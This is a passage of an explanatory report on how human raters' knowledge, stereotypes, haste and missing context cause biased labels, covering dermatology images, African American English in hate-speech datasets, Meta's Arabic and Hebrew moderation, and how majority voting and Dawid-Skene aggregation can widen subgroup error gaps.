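Familiarity cannot explain everything, because dark streaks in the nails are also more common in people with darker skin, and the dermatologists still recognised them better on light skin. The study used only one photograph per disease and skin type, so a single hard picture could produce a large gap. The dermatologists had some idea of their limits, rating their confidence at 61.7 out of 100 for darker skin and 73.9 for light skin. This suggests that a labelling operation could ask raters how sure they are and send the doubtful cases to a specialist.

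Ding, Chin and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy in dermatology across skin tones*, reviewed 16 comparisons of doctors and medical students, including the two by Groh's and Krefting's teams. Accuracy was lower on darker skin in 11, higher in three, and not significantly different in two. The reviewers rated the certainty of this evidence as very low, partly because the methods varied widely and only three comparisons involved real patients. The skin type of the person making the diagnosis made no significant difference.

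None of the 16 studies took place in a country where most people have darker skin, so it remains unclear whether doctors lack practice with dark skin or some diseases are harder to see on it. An experiment in Nigeria or Kenya might show which. If dermatologists there did better on dark skin than on light, lack of practice would be the more likely explanation, and a labelling company could fix much of the problem by hiring or training different raters. If they showed the same gap as German dermatologists, the difficulty would lie in the photographs, and new raters would help much less.

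All three AI skin-cancer models that Daneshjou and colleagues tested had a lower AUC on dark skin, by 0.09 to 0.15. Researchers have mostly blamed training data with too few dark-skinned patients, but Kunwor, Poudel and colleagues (2026) argue in *Disease Burden over Skin Tone* that unfamiliar diseases matter more. They trained a model on images of skin cancer and related growths, and measured its balanced accuracy, which is the average of its accuracy on each category. It scored 0.62 on the kinds of disease it had learned and 0.21 on a collection of mostly other conditions, such as rashes and infections. Guessing among the seven categories would score 0.14. On the Stanford photographs, the gap between the best and worst skin-tone groups was only 0.10 to 0.18 for the four models they tried. The gap had no consistent direction, and the cancer-trained model did worst on the lightest skin.

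One of these effects comes from sorting diseases into seven or eight categories and the other from a yes-or-no question about cancer, so they are on different scales and can be compared only roughly. Each skin-tone group had only 55 to 77 test images, too few to establish the direction of any difference between groups. The design also relies on the Stanford photographs having a broadly similar mix of diseases across skin tones, but uncommon cancers were far more frequent on dark skin. A meta-analysis, *Equity and Generalizability of Artificial Intelligence for Skin-Lesion Diagnosis* (2025), pooled earlier results and did find a disadvantage for darker skin, with an AUC lower by 0.07.

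Still, the arithmetic on the dermatologists' own labels points the same way as the work of Kunwor and colleagues. Both skin tone and the mix of diseases probably matter, and their shares are uncertain. The same ambiguity could arise in any labelling operation. If raters do badly on one group's items, the items may be unfamiliar because of whom they concern, or because that group's items happen to include more of the unusual kinds. The first possibility calls for training on more of the group's ordinary items, and the second for training on the unusual kinds, whichever group they come from. (An unfamiliar dialect can defeat a rater in much the same way as an unfamiliar rash.)

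### Stereotypes

A rater with a stereotype may know what to look for but require less evidence to label one group's items "violating" than another's. This is in effect a lower cutoff for that group, so the rater labels more of its harmless items "violating" and misses fewer of its real violations. Missing knowledge, by contrast, should raise one or both of these error rates without lowering either.

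Haliburton, Ghebremedhin and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating Labeler Bias in Face Annotation for Machine Learning*, looked for stereotypes in a task that gave raters almost nothing else to judge by. They asked 98 people, 14 from each of seven ethnic groups, to estimate strangers' incomes from portraits on a slider from "low" to "high". The portraits showed people aged about 27 to 40 with neutral expressions and plain backgrounds. Each rater saw one man and one woman from each ethnic group, and also judged how warm, competent, competitive and high in status each person seemed.

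The ethnicity of the person in the portrait had a large effect on income estimates and a significant effect on all the other ratings. The rater's ethnicity made no significant difference to income estimates by itself. But it interacted with the portrait's ethnicity for every rating except warmth, so raters from different groups did not all judge the same faces in the same way. The rater's sex had no significant effect on any rating, and the sex of the person in the portrait affected only warmth. Since the raters were already balanced, recruiting a more diverse workforce would probably not have removed the effect of the portraits' ethnicity.

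This is evidence of bias in the labels, but not of labelling error, because nobody knew the true incomes. The researchers plotted the ratings for each ethnic group but chose not to analyse the direction of the bias for each one, partly because they did not want to pass judgement on particular groups. The study used only eight portraits per ethnic group, so differences in clothing or photo quality could explain part of the effect. Even if average incomes differ between groups, a rater who relies on ethnicity will tend to overestimate the incomes of poorer people in the richer group and underestimate those of richer people in the poorer group.

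In *It's Trying Too Hard to Look Real*, Mink, Wei and colleagues (2024) asked 695 Americans, with nearly equal numbers of Black women, Black men, white women and white men, to judge whether LinkedIn profiles were real or computer-generated. Every profile was real, so the researchers could count each answer of "artificial" as a false positive. Some raters saw only a photograph and first name, some only the "about" text, and some the whole profile. The table gives the share of profiles that raters wrongly called artificial.

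| Owner of the profile | Photograph and name | Full profile | Text only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black women | 28.4% | 36.3% | 44.3% |
| Black men | 34.3% | 41.7% | 45.2% |
| White women | 41.9% | 41.6% | 43.0% |
| White men | 43.6% | 45.8% | 44.5% |

When raters saw only the photograph and name, they were significantly more suspicious of white people than of Black people. With full profiles, the only significant difference was between Black women and white men, and with text alone there was none. Gender made no significant difference within either race. Raters were also less suspicious of people of their own race and gender, but only when they saw just the photograph and name. In that case they called 33.1 per cent of people like themselves artificial, compared with 38.4 per cent of others. Raters with experience as moderators did not differ significantly from the rest, but this check was exploratory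 and fewer than a fifth of raters had such experience.

Hiding the photograph and name, an obvious remedy for stereotyping, did close the gap here. But it raised the error rate for Black people to the level that white people already faced, and did not make judgements more accurate for any group.

The raters' explanations suggest that stereotypes, including some about technology, influenced their judgements. One rater reasoned that AI "has a hard time with Black faces and hair", so a convincing picture of a Black woman was probably genuine. Stereotypes could also count against Black users, as when a rater called one man's profile artificial partly because "I haven't met many Black men named Adam."

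Leniency towards real Black users might also let more fake Black profiles through, which would fit the pattern of one error rate rising as the other falls. The experiment contained no fakes, so it could not test this. Some of the extra suspicion of white faces may also come from the difficulty of the task. Mink and colleagues cite earlier work by Nightingale and Farid in which people were worst at classifying AI-generated faces when the faces were white. If white fakes are more convincing, real white faces are harder to tell apart from them. The raters also knew they were looking for fakes, which probably made them more suspicious than usual, so the percentages are a poor guide to how often real moderators make this mistake.

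### Haste and unclear grading

A rater who has too little time will tend to judge an item by whatever is quickest to notice, such as a word on a list of slurs. Suppose the rater judges a share $h$ of posts by that cue alone and gets the rest right. If the cue appears in a share $q_g$ of group $g$'s harmless posts and a share $r_g$ of its violating ones, then

$$\text{FPR}_g = h\,q_g \qquad \text{FNR}_g = h\,(1-r_g)$$

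In an invented example, a slur appears in 10 per cent of group A's harmless posts, because its members have reclaimed the word, and in 1 per cent of group B's. If raters judge half of all posts at a glance and flag any of those that contain the slur, the false positive rates are 5 per cent for A and 0.5 per cent for B. If they have time to read nine posts in ten properly, the rates fall to 1 per cent and 0.1 per cent. The raters have the same knowledge in both cases and treat the groups alike, but the gap is five times as wide when they are hurried. Hurried raters also miss more violating posts that do not contain the slur, such as coded insults.

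Many raters are probably short of time. AWU-CWA and TechEquity's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* (2025) draws on a survey of 160 people in the United States who train and test AI systems, and on interviews with 15. Employers give some of them an estimated time for each task, and more than half of those workers felt it was often too short to do the task accurately. Of all respondents, 87 per cent said they regularly got tasks they had not been adequately trained to do. Two-thirds spent at least three hours a week waiting at their computers for work, and only 30 per cent said they were paid when no tasks were available. Unpaid waiting gives workers an incentive to take on tasks they do not understand, so bad working conditions may also worsen the problem of missing knowledge.

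Workers also complained that they did not know how their employers evaluated them. A rater who does not know what counts as a good answer may choose the label that seems least likely to get them into trouble. If that label is "violating", groups with many borderline posts will have more of them removed.

AWU-CWA, a union that represents such workers, and TechEquity, an advocacy group, are both campaigning for better conditions. Their figures come from workers' testimony. They did not time the tasks, check the labels or compare errors between groups, so the link between haste and unfairness is still an inference. The closest experimental evidence is probably the photograph-and-name condition in the work of Mink and colleagues, which resembles what a moderator might take in at a glance and produced the widest gaps. But those raters were given less information, not less time. A company could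 test the effect of haste directly by giving randomly chosen raters twice as long and comparing their error rates for each group with those of the other raters.

### Missing context

Even a careful, knowledgeable and unprejudiced rater sometimes cannot label an item correctly, because the screen doesn't show a fact that the label depends on. Errors should then cluster on those items, and their direction depends on what raters assume about the missing fact. For example, raters who assume that a slur is an attack produce more false positives for people who reclaim slurs, while assuming that a mark on the skin is harmless leads to more false negatives for patients with cancer.

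All the photograph-based experiments on skin disease have this problem to some degree. In a clinic, a dermatologist can change the light, look at the rest of the body and ask how long a rash has been there. Groh and colleagues think the lack of such information helps explain why even specialists identified the right disease only 38 per cent of the time. Photographs may also lose more information on dark skin, because redness is hard to capture there and cameras may not balance the colours well. Ratings of picture quality would not necessarily reveal this. The three dermatologists who labelled the Stanford photographs also scored their quality, and the scores did not differ significantly between light and dark skin.

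Some of the errors in these experiments that seem to come from missing knowledge may therefore come from missing context. To distinguish the two, the same doctors could diagnose the same patients twice, once from a photograph and once in person. If the gap in accuracy between skin tones disappeared in person, better training on photographs would be the wrong remedy.

More context can also narrow a gap without improving the labels. When Mink and colleagues showed raters the full profile instead of just the photograph and name, the gap between Black women and white men shrank from about 15 points to about 10, but the average false positive rate across the four groups rose from 37 to 41 per cent. Raters found more to be suspicious of in the extra text, and several treated flawless grammar as a sign of AI.

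## Dialect and language in the labelling of speech

A rater who does not know a dialect lacks both knowledge and context. They may not know its words or the ways its speakers greet, tease and insult each other. Much of the research on how this affects labels concerns African American English (AAE), a group of varieties of English that many Black Americans and some other people use. The best-documented case inside a company concerns Arabic.

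### African American English in two training sets

*The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019) begins with phrases that speakers of African American English (AAE) understand as harmless. Perspective API, a widely used toxicity scorer from Google's sister company Jigsaw, scored "I saw his ass yesterday" at 95 per cent and "I saw him yesterday" at 6 per cent. Jigsaw had trained it on the answers of online workers who saw only the text of each comment.

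To find out whether labels caused such results, the team examined two sets of tweets that researchers often use to train hate speech detectors. Online workers had labelled both. The Davidson set, which Thomas Davidson and colleagues published in 2017, contains 24,783 tweets labelled "hate speech", "offensive" or "none". The Founta set, from 2018, contains about 100,000 labelled "hateful", "abusive", "spam" or "none".

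Neither set records who wrote the tweets, so the team estimated how likely each tweet was to be in AAE. They used a statistical model that other researchers had trained on 60 million tweets and census data about the places the tweets came from. This probability correlated with the label "offensive" at 0.42 in the Davidson set and with "abusive" at 0.35 in the Founta set, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. The correlations with the most serious labels were much weaker, at −0.06 for "hate speech" and 0.14 for "hateful". Raters seem to have associated the dialect with rudeness more than with hatred.

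The team then trained a neural network on each set and compared its predictions for new tweets with the raters' labels. "White-aligned" English is language that the statistical model associates with white Americans.

| | AAE | White-aligned English |
|---|---|---|
| **Trained on the Davidson set** | | |
| Accuracy | 94.3% | 87.5% |
| False positive rate for "offensive" | 46.3% | 9.0% |
| Other tweets wrongly called "none" | 1.1% | 7.9% |
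| **Trained on the Founta set** | | |
| Accuracy | 81.4% | 82.7% |
| False positive rate for "abusive" | 26.0% | 4.5% |
| Other tweets wrongly called "none" | 4.2% | 30.5% |

Both networks flagged inoffensive tweets far more often when they were in AAE, and were much more likely to pass a tweet as inoffensive, despite raters having marked it as a problem, when it was white-aligned. Accuracy does not reveal these differences, and on the Davidson set it was higher for AAE.

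The same networks also labelled tweets from outside the two sets. Among 56 million tweets, the first network labelled 38.7 per cent of those in AAE as offensive, compared with 18.5 per cent of those in white-aligned English. The team repeated the test on 5.4 million tweets by people who had stated their race in a survey, so it did not have to guess their race from their language. The gap was smaller there, with the network labelling 20.0 per cent of Black users' tweets as offensive and 13.5 per cent of white users'.

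### How much of this is labelling error?

The false positive rates in the table measure the networks against the raters, so they cannot reveal whether the raters were right. The share of subgroup $g$'s tweets that raters label offensive is

$$s_g = \pi_g\,(1-\text{FNR}_g) + (1-\pi_g)\,\text{FPR}_g$$

where $\pi_g$ is the prevalence of truly offensive tweets. Without expert labels, researchers observe only $s_g$. A gap between two subgroups could come from different error rates, different prevalence or both. Sap and colleagues had no expert labels. In a footnote, they assume that the average tweet is no more toxic in one dialect than in another, and add that checking this would take a deep understanding of each community's norms.

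The assumption may well fail inside the Davidson set, though it is reasonable for tweets in general. The set's compilers searched Twitter for words from a crowdsourced dictionary of hate speech. Some of those words are common in AAE, so many of the AAE tweets were included because they contain a listed word. In the table, the first network got only 5.7 per cent of AAE tweets wrong, yet it wrongly flagged 46.3 per cent of those that raters had not called offensive. Both figures can be true only if raters had labelled at least 87 per cent of the AAE test tweets offensive. The 46.3 per cent rate therefore applies to at most about one in eight of those tweets. Part of the correlation between dialect and label must reflect how the compilers chose the tweets.

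The paper's experiment avoids this problem because it changed what raters knew while keeping the tweets the same. The team took 1,351 tweets from the two sets and collected five new answers for each under three conditions, with different workers in each condition. The first group saw only the tweet. The second also saw the tweet's probable dialect and was told to treat it as a clue to the author's race. The third was encouraged to consider the author's likely race, for example that an AAE tweet probably came from a Black user.

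| Could this AAE tweet offend anyone? | No | Maybe | Yes | Mean score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tweet only | 32.3% | 25.1% | 42.5% | 0.55 |
| Dialect given | 44.1% | 22.7% | 33.1% | 0.44 |
| Likely race given | 41.4% | 28.4% | 30.1% | 0.44 |

The score is 0 for "no", 0.5 for "maybe" and 1 for "yes". Raters also said whether each tweet offended them personally. On that question, mentioning race lowered the mean score from 0.33 to 0.25, while mentioning dialect made no significant difference.

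The drop from 0.55 to 0.44 is the paper's best evidence that labels depend on what raters know about the speaker, because neither prevalence nor the choice of tweets can explain it. It is weaker evidence that the original labels were wrong. Raters may have become more lenient because they understood the tweets better, or because instructions about race made them anxious not to seem prejudiced. Sap and colleagues raise the second possibility, and three-quarters of their raters were white. Taken literally, the question was whether anybody might take offence, and learning the author's dialect should hardly change the answer. Raters were probably judging something closer to whether the tweet was meant to offend.

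Fluent AAE speakers could settle much of this by labelling the same tweets with no hint about race. If their labels matched those of the raters who had received the hint, the hint probably corrected an error. If they matched the original labels, the hint probably just made the raters polite.

Showing raters an author's background may also backfire. In *Handling Bias in Toxic Speech Detection*, Garg, Masud and colleagues (2022) call it a "double-edged sword" because a rater who dislikes a group can use the information against its members.

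### Words that decide the label

Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019), in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, tested five training sets, including the one that Davidson had helped to create. They trained a simple model on each set, using only the words and short phrases in the tweets. They then applied the models to tweets by people whose language closely matched that of Black or white Americans, according to the statistical model that Sap and colleagues used.

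| Training set | Label | Black-aligned tweets | White-aligned tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson | Offensive | 17.3% | 6.5% |
| Davidson | Hate speech | 4.9% | 1.9% |
| Founta | Abusive | 17.8% | 8.0% |
| Founta | Hate speech | 11.1% | 6.1% |
| Golbeck | Harassment | 3.2% | 2.3% |
| Waseem and Hovy | Sexism | 8.3% | 4.8% |
| Waseem | Sexism | 2.3% | 1.2% |

Every set produced a gap in the same direction for these labels, except for the "racism" labels in the last two sets, which the models hardly ever assigned. The raters for the Waseem set were feminist and anti-racist activists, chosen for their expertise on abuse, who did not necessarily know the dialect. The model trained on their labels classified black-aligned tweets as sexist almost twice as often.

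The researchers then compared only tweets that contained the same word. One such word was the spelling of the n-word that ends in "-a", which many Black Americans use casually. Among tweets with this word, the model trained on the Davidson set labelled 41.8 per cent of black-aligned tweets offensive and 57.8 per cent hate speech, compared with 34.7 and 64.5 per cent of white-aligned tweets. More than 99 per cent of the tweets in each group therefore received one of these labels. The instructions for the Davidson set had told raters to judge the whole tweet and its context and not to react to particular words. The model still learned from their labels to react to the word, although a model this crude would exaggerate any tendency in the labels.

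Black-aligned tweets contained the word 15 times as often, so a model that always flags it will mostly flag Black users. But the word explains only a small part of the disparity. It appeared in about 2.25 per cent of black-aligned tweets, and a sexist insult, which the model also flagged almost every time, appeared in 1.7 per cent. The model flagged black-aligned tweets more often by 14 percentage points, and the two words together account for at most about 3 of those points. The rest must come from other vocabulary, some of which may be abusive and some of which may be harmless and merely typical of AAE.

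Davidson and colleagues could not separate the two because they had no reliable labels for abuse. Their analysis may also be circular, since the statistical model may recognise black-aligned language partly by words that raters tend to label as abusive.

Their paper also notes that 48 per cent of the workers who labelled the Founta set were in Venezuela, and that the set's compilers did not consider whether these workers understood English well enough for the task.

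### Raters' beliefs

If raters penalise AAE out of prejudice, prejudiced raters should do it most. Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Annotators with Attitudes*. In the first of two experiments, 641 Americans answered questions from an established scale of racist beliefs and rated 15 posts: five in AAE, five prejudiced against Black people, and five that merely contained swear words.

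Raters who scored higher on the scale were much less likely to see the prejudiced posts as racist (correlation −0.57) and slightly more likely to call the AAE posts racist (correlation 0.09). Squaring these correlations shows that scores account for about a third of the variation in ratings of the prejudiced posts, but less than one per cent for the AAE posts. Beliefs had no significant relationship with how *offensive* raters found the AAE posts. Racist beliefs therefore seem to matter far more for overlooking abuse of Black people than for objecting to posts in AAE.

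Black and white raters did not differ significantly in how offensive they found the AAE posts, which the team had not expected. Only about 80 of the raters were Black, and the five posts contained no swear words or slurs, so the experiment could have missed a difference in how the two groups rate such words. In the second experiment, 173 people rated 571 posts, some of which contained swear words or slurs. Conservative raters found AAE posts somewhat more offensive and more racist than liberal raters did, and the difference was larger for posts with the "-a" spelling of the n-word. The raters' race again made no significant difference.

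These raters gave their personal opinions, whereas a company's raters apply a labelling policy. Even so, the results suggest that recruiting Black raters may not be enough to fix labels for AAE. A company might do better to test whether its raters understand the dialect.

### Arabic and Hebrew in May 2021

In May 2021, violence broke out in Israel and the Palestinian territories, and Palestinian users complained that Facebook and Instagram were removing their posts. The Oversight Board called for an independent review of whether Meta moderated Arabic and Hebrew without bias. Meta commissioned the review from BSR, a business consultancy, which published *Human Rights Due Diligence of Meta's Impacts in Israel and Palestine in May 2021* in 2022.

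BSR looked at internal data and individual cases, and interviewed staff and affected people. It found both kinds of error in both languages, but Meta wrongly removed more content in Arabic, after adjusting for the number of speakers, and left up more rule-breaking content in Hebrew. Meta's software also detected possible violations at a much higher rate in Arabic than in Hebrew. Meta had a model for detecting hostile speech in Arabic but none for Hebrew, and it had lost Hebrew-speaking staff and contractors in the weeks before the crisis.

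BSR suggested that the mistaken removals in Arabic may have happened because Meta sent posts to raters who did not understand the dialect, and because its models were less accurate on Palestinian Arabic. BSR thought that sending posts to the wrong raters had probably contributed to the models' inaccuracy, since Meta trained the models on raters' decisions. Arabic is especially prone to these problems. According to the Middle East Institute, its spoken dialects differ considerably from the standard written form that developers use to train language software. Hebrew is more uniform, and most of its speakers live in Israel, so its raters were likely to know both the language and the context.

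In one well-documented error, a contractor's employee added #AlAqsa to a list of blocked hashtags while copying terms from a US Treasury list that included the Al Aqsa Brigade, an armed group. The hashtag mostly referred to the Al-Aqsa Mosque in Jerusalem, one of the holiest sites in Islam, and Instagram hid it from search results during the crisis.

Wrongful removals led to "false strikes", which made users' posts harder to find and remained unless the user appealed. On the worst days, raters had up to ten times the usual number of cases, so haste may explain some errors that look like ignorance of a dialect.

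BSR's report is good evidence that Meta treated the two languages differently, but it does not show how much of the difference was due to rater error. BSR presented dialect as a possible cause for Meta to investigate and published no error rates. Nobody knew how common violating posts were in each language, so BSR could not calculate how many posts should have been removed.

Meta's policy also contributed, because it banned praise of organisations that the US government lists as terrorist and made no exception for praising what they do as a government. Hamas governed Gaza, so Palestinians risked breaking the rule when they discussed their own politics. As with the ban on "shaheed", raters who removed such posts were applying the policy correctly, so sending the posts to Palestinian raters would not have kept them online. BSR found no evidence of intentional bias, but concluded that Meta's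 policies and practices had unintentionally affected Palestinian and Arabic-speaking users differently.

### What Meta has changed

In its response, Meta (2022) said it had launched a model for detecting violations in Hebrew. It was still considering whether to send Arabic posts to raters by dialect, and said that publishing its response did not mean it accepted BSR's findings. Meta (2023) reported that a review of two years of data had shown that matching raters to dialects would make its moderation of the most serious Arabic content more precise. The work was unfinished when Meta (2024) published its next update.

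The system started in November 2024, three and a half years after the crisis. According to Meta (2025), it detects the dialect of a post and gives priority to the raters most likely to understand it. Meta says it expects fewer errors as a result, but it has not published error rates from before and after the change. The system can directly help only with posts that people review. Posts that AI models review may also benefit if the models are trained on the better labels and Meta removes or corrects the old ones.

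Recognising dialects is at least feasible for people. *ArabicDialectSafety* (2026) is a set of test questions for AI safety systems in standard Arabic and five dialects. Its raters agreed closely on which dialect a text was in (Cohen's kappa of 0.91, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect) and on whether it was safe (0.88). But raters wrote the texts themselves, and real posts are probably harder to classify.

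Meta rejected or dropped some recommendations that would have helped outsiders check its progress. BSR had asked it to track how much hate speech targets each protected group, such as Jews or Muslims, but Meta decided in 2025 to take no further action, citing limited resources and other priorities. Without figures for each group, it is hard to tell whether raters miss more attacks on one than on another. Paul (2024), in *Israel/OPT*, reported for the *Guardian* that Meta had a system for evaluating its moderation in Arabic but not in Hebrew. If so, even Meta could not have compared the two.

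Two years after BSR's report, ARTICLE 19's *Israel and Palestine* argued that Meta was still removing too much content about Palestine and leaving up too much inflammatory speech in Hebrew. ARTICLE 19, which campaigns for freedom of expression, made this criticism too early to judge the new system's effects.

### Whether the disparity persists

In *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) audited five moderation services from Google, Amazon, Microsoft, OpenAI and Jigsaw. In 2024 they sent the services more than five million queries based on four public datasets. All five services tended to flag reclaimed slurs, replies that condemned hate speech, and harmless posts about Black, Jewish, Muslim and LGBTQIA+ people. They also missed hatred expressed without slurs. The audit did not test dialect as such, but many of the mistakes resemble the flagging of AAE, because in both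 cases the presence of a word affects the result more than how the word is used.

The error rates varied widely between datasets. Jigsaw's Perspective API wrongly flagged 1.2 per cent of harmless texts in a dataset of computer-generated, mostly indirect hate speech, but missed 75.4 per cent of the hateful ones. In a dataset of short, explicit posts, it wrongly flagged 42.3 per cent of the harmless posts and missed 20.6 per cent of the hateful ones. Hartmann and colleagues treated the datasets' labels as correct. If raters had wrongly labelled reclaimed slurs as hateful, a service that correctly did not flag them would have been counted as missing hate speech.

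In *Policy Over Purpose*, Chance and Chang (2026) used a better standard for reclaimed slurs by comparing systems' results with labels from at least five members of the community concerned. They tested eight language models and moderation systems, plus Perspective API, on 300 posts that each contained one of three slurs. No system reliably agreed with the community, and all did worst on language that Black communities have reclaimed. Giving models explicit definitions of reclaimed and derogatory use changed their explanations more than their decisions.

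The raters in this audit assumed that the author belonged to the group. Some of the systems return only a safety verdict and have no basis for this assumption, so part of the disagreement may come from missing context. The researchers also counted any "unsafe" verdict from one of these systems as a judgement that the slur was derogatory, even if something else in the post had triggered it. The general-purpose models they tested, such as GPT-4o, were well behind the best available by the time the audit appeared.

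More capable moderation systems do not necessarily narrow the gap between languages. In *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026) tested five systems, from a list of keywords to two current multilingual models, on telling harmful messages from harmless lookalikes in 11 languages. The more capable systems did better in nine languages but remained close to chance in Arabic and in Hindi written in Roman letters, so the gap between the best- and worst-served languages grew. Two of the three researchers work for a company that sells safety software, though all the systems they tested were open.

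None of these audits shows how much of the disparity comes from labels. Companies disclose little about their training data, and modern language models also learn from vast amounts of unlabelled text. To isolate the effect of labels, researchers could ask speakers of a dialect to relabel an existing training set, retrain the same model on it, and measure how much the disparity shrinks.

The closest approach so far is probably Bazaid and Zubiaga's *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026). They collected 6,731 YouTube comments in Saudi, Egyptian and Moroccan Arabic, and had three native speakers of each dialect label its comments for sexism. At first they required only that raters live in the dialect's country. Some raters, one of whom was from another country, then gave answers markedly different from the others', so they began to require that raters also be born in the dialect's country and hold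 its nationality.

Even with these labels, the models they tested tended to do worse on Egyptian Arabic, and neither the mix of comments nor the strength of the dialect fully explained the difference. The difference was clearest for large language models that had not been trained on the new labels. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra also flagged too many harmless comments about gender, such as religious advice on modest dress, even when given the raters' definition of sexism. Mismatched raters cannot have caused these errors through the test labels, although they may have influenced what the models learned earlier. Only three people labelled each dialect, so the Egyptian result could partly reflect the habits of its three raters.

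## When disagreement is error, and what combining raters' labels does

Companies often have several raters label the same item, expecting the others to outvote one person's mistake. Suppose three raters each mislabel 20 per cent of posts, and their mistakes are independent. The majority is then wrong only when at least two of them err on the same post, which has a probability of

$$3 \times 0.2^2 \times 0.8 + 0.2^3 = 0.104$$

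A *majority vote* therefore gets 10.4 per cent of posts wrong, about half as many as a single rater. With five raters, the figure falls to 5.8 per cent.

Majority voting works only if raters' mistakes are independent. If three raters misread the same 20 per cent of posts because none of them knows the dialect, the majority gets all of those posts wrong, and a majority of thirty such raters would too. Voting can also make the labels worse. If each rater has a 70 per cent chance of mistaking a reclaimed slur for an attack, a majority of three wrongly flags 78 per cent of such posts, and a majority of five flags 84 per cent. Adding raters may therefore improve the labels for most users while making them worse for one subgroup.

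Adding a few people who know the dialect to a general pool of raters helps little. If one rater in ten knows it and the company assigns three raters to each post at random, 27 per cent of posts will reach at least one such rater, but fewer than 3 per cent will reach the two needed to win the vote. *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift* (2024) similarly argues that recruiting diverse raters is not enough when few people label each item and the majority's answer replaces everyone else's. Sending posts to raters who know the dialect, as Meta began to do in 2024, should work much better.

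Majority voting can also widen a gap between groups on borderline posts. If each rater independently labels 60 per cent of group A's borderline posts "violating" and 40 per cent of group B's, the gap is 20 percentage points for one rater, 30 for a majority of three and 37 for a majority of five. Singer, Gruffaz and colleagues (2026) warn in *Optimal Fair Aggregation of Crowdsourced Noisy Labels using Demographic Parity Constraints* that majority voting can accumulate a shared bias in this way when there are few raters. They also prove that if enough raters are reliably right about both groups' items, the gap after voting approaches the gap in the true labels as the number of raters grows.

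Their remedy, which requires no expert labels, adjusts the combined labels until both groups have nearly the same share of positives. But if one group really breaks the rule more often, the adjustment will introduce new errors.

### Weighting raters by their estimated accuracy

A majority vote counts a careless rater as much as a careful one. The 1979 Dawid–Skene model estimates how careful each rater is from the labels alone. It assumes that every item has a true label that nobody observes, and that every rater has their own error rates. For a yes-or-no label, these are a false positive rate and a false negative rate.

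1. Guess the true labels, typically by majority vote.
2. Treat the guesses as correct, and count how often each rater departs from them. This gives an estimated error table for each rater.
3. Use the tables to recalculate the probability that each item is positive.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimates stop changing.

If $T_i$ is the hidden true label of item $i$ and $\pi$ is the estimated prevalence, step 3 calculates the odds that the item is positive, given the raters' answers, as

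$$\frac{P(T_i=1)}{P(T_i=0)} = \frac{\pi}{1-\pi} \prod_{j\,\text{said yes}} \frac{1-\text{FNR}_j}{\text{FPR}_j} \prod_{j\,\text{said no}} \frac{\text{FNR}_j}{1-\text{FPR}_j}$$

A rater's "yes" multiplies the odds that the true label is "yes" by 9 if the rater's error rates are both 10 per cent, but by only 1.5 if they are both 40 per cent.

*Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) reports a simulation with three labels per item, in which most raters were competent but missed positives more often than they raised false alarms. Dawid–Skene recovered 88.1 per cent of the true labels, compared with 79.4 per cent for majority vote. But the method needs many labels from each rater to estimate the tables. Singer and colleagues found that majority vote beat a similar weighting method on online comments labelled for toxicity, even though that method had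 true labels to learn from. They attributed this to the raters, who were already reliable and often labelled only a few comments each.

The main fairness danger is that the model can underestimate the accuracy of the few raters who understand a subgroup. Suppose ten raters label the same 1,000 posts. All ten label 900 correctly, including 200 that break the rule. The other 100 are harmless posts in which speakers of a dialect use a reclaimed slur. Two raters know the dialect and label these harmless, while the other eight label them violating. The majority vote in step 1 counts all 100 as violating, so the two raters who were right appear to have missed 100 of 300 violations.

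| | Two raters who know the dialect | Eight who do not |
|---|---|---|
| Actual false positive rate | 0% | 12.5% |
| Actual false negative rate | 0% | 0% |
| Estimated false positive rate | 0% | 0% |
| Estimated false negative rate | 33% | 0% |

The estimates then reinforce the original guess, because eight raters who appear perfect outvote two who appear lax. The two also lose influence over every other post they label. If the company uses these estimates to decide which raters to keep, it may dismiss the only people who can read the dialect.

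In *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels*, a survey of such methods, Ibrahim, Traganitis and colleagues (2024) warn that the procedure can settle on a solution that is not the best fit to the data. A better search would not help here, because the wrong solution fits the votes far better than the truth does. The model assumes that raters' mistakes on items with the same true label are independent. Under that assumption, eight people are extremely unlikely to make the same 100 mistakes, so two lax raters are a much more likely explanation of the votes.

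*A General Model for Aggregating Annotations* (2023) found a related weakness in simulations of more complex labelling tasks, where weighting raters by their agreement with others generally helped less when unreliable raters were the majority. Estimating a separate error table for each subgroup's posts would keep the problem from affecting other posts, but it would not correct the 100 labels, because the eight raters are still the majority there.

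### Two views of disagreement

Calling the eight raters wrong assumes that each post has a right answer. One view is that the policy determines that answer, so any label that departs from it is an error. The other is that questions such as whether a post is offensive have no single answer, and that a dataset should keep the differences between groups of raters because they are informative.

In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2022) distinguish two approaches to labelling. In *prescriptive* labelling, raters set their own opinions aside and apply the single standard in the guidelines. In *descriptive* labelling, raters give their own opinions, as in a survey. Röttger and colleagues argue that both approaches are legitimate but that whoever builds a dataset should choose between them.

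Prescriptive labelling suits a company that needs a model to follow its policy consistently. When raters disagree, either someone has misapplied the guidelines or the guidelines are unclear, and both problems need fixing. Outsiders can also read a written standard and object to it, as the Oversight Board did with the ban on "shaheed". But whoever chooses the standard may not consult the people it affects most. No guidelines cover every case, so raters still have to use their own judgement in some.

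Descriptive labelling can show which posts divide people and whom they offend. It is expensive because a fair picture of opinion on each post may require dozens or even hundreds of raters from the relevant population. It also makes quality hard to check, since a dissenting answer may be a sincere opinion or a mistake.

Many datasets have labels that fall between a careful application of a policy and a survey of opinion. Röttger and colleagues place the Davidson tweets there, because the raters received a brief definition of hate speech but still had to judge matters such as the author's intent. This helps explain why the argument over African American English in that dataset is so hard to settle.

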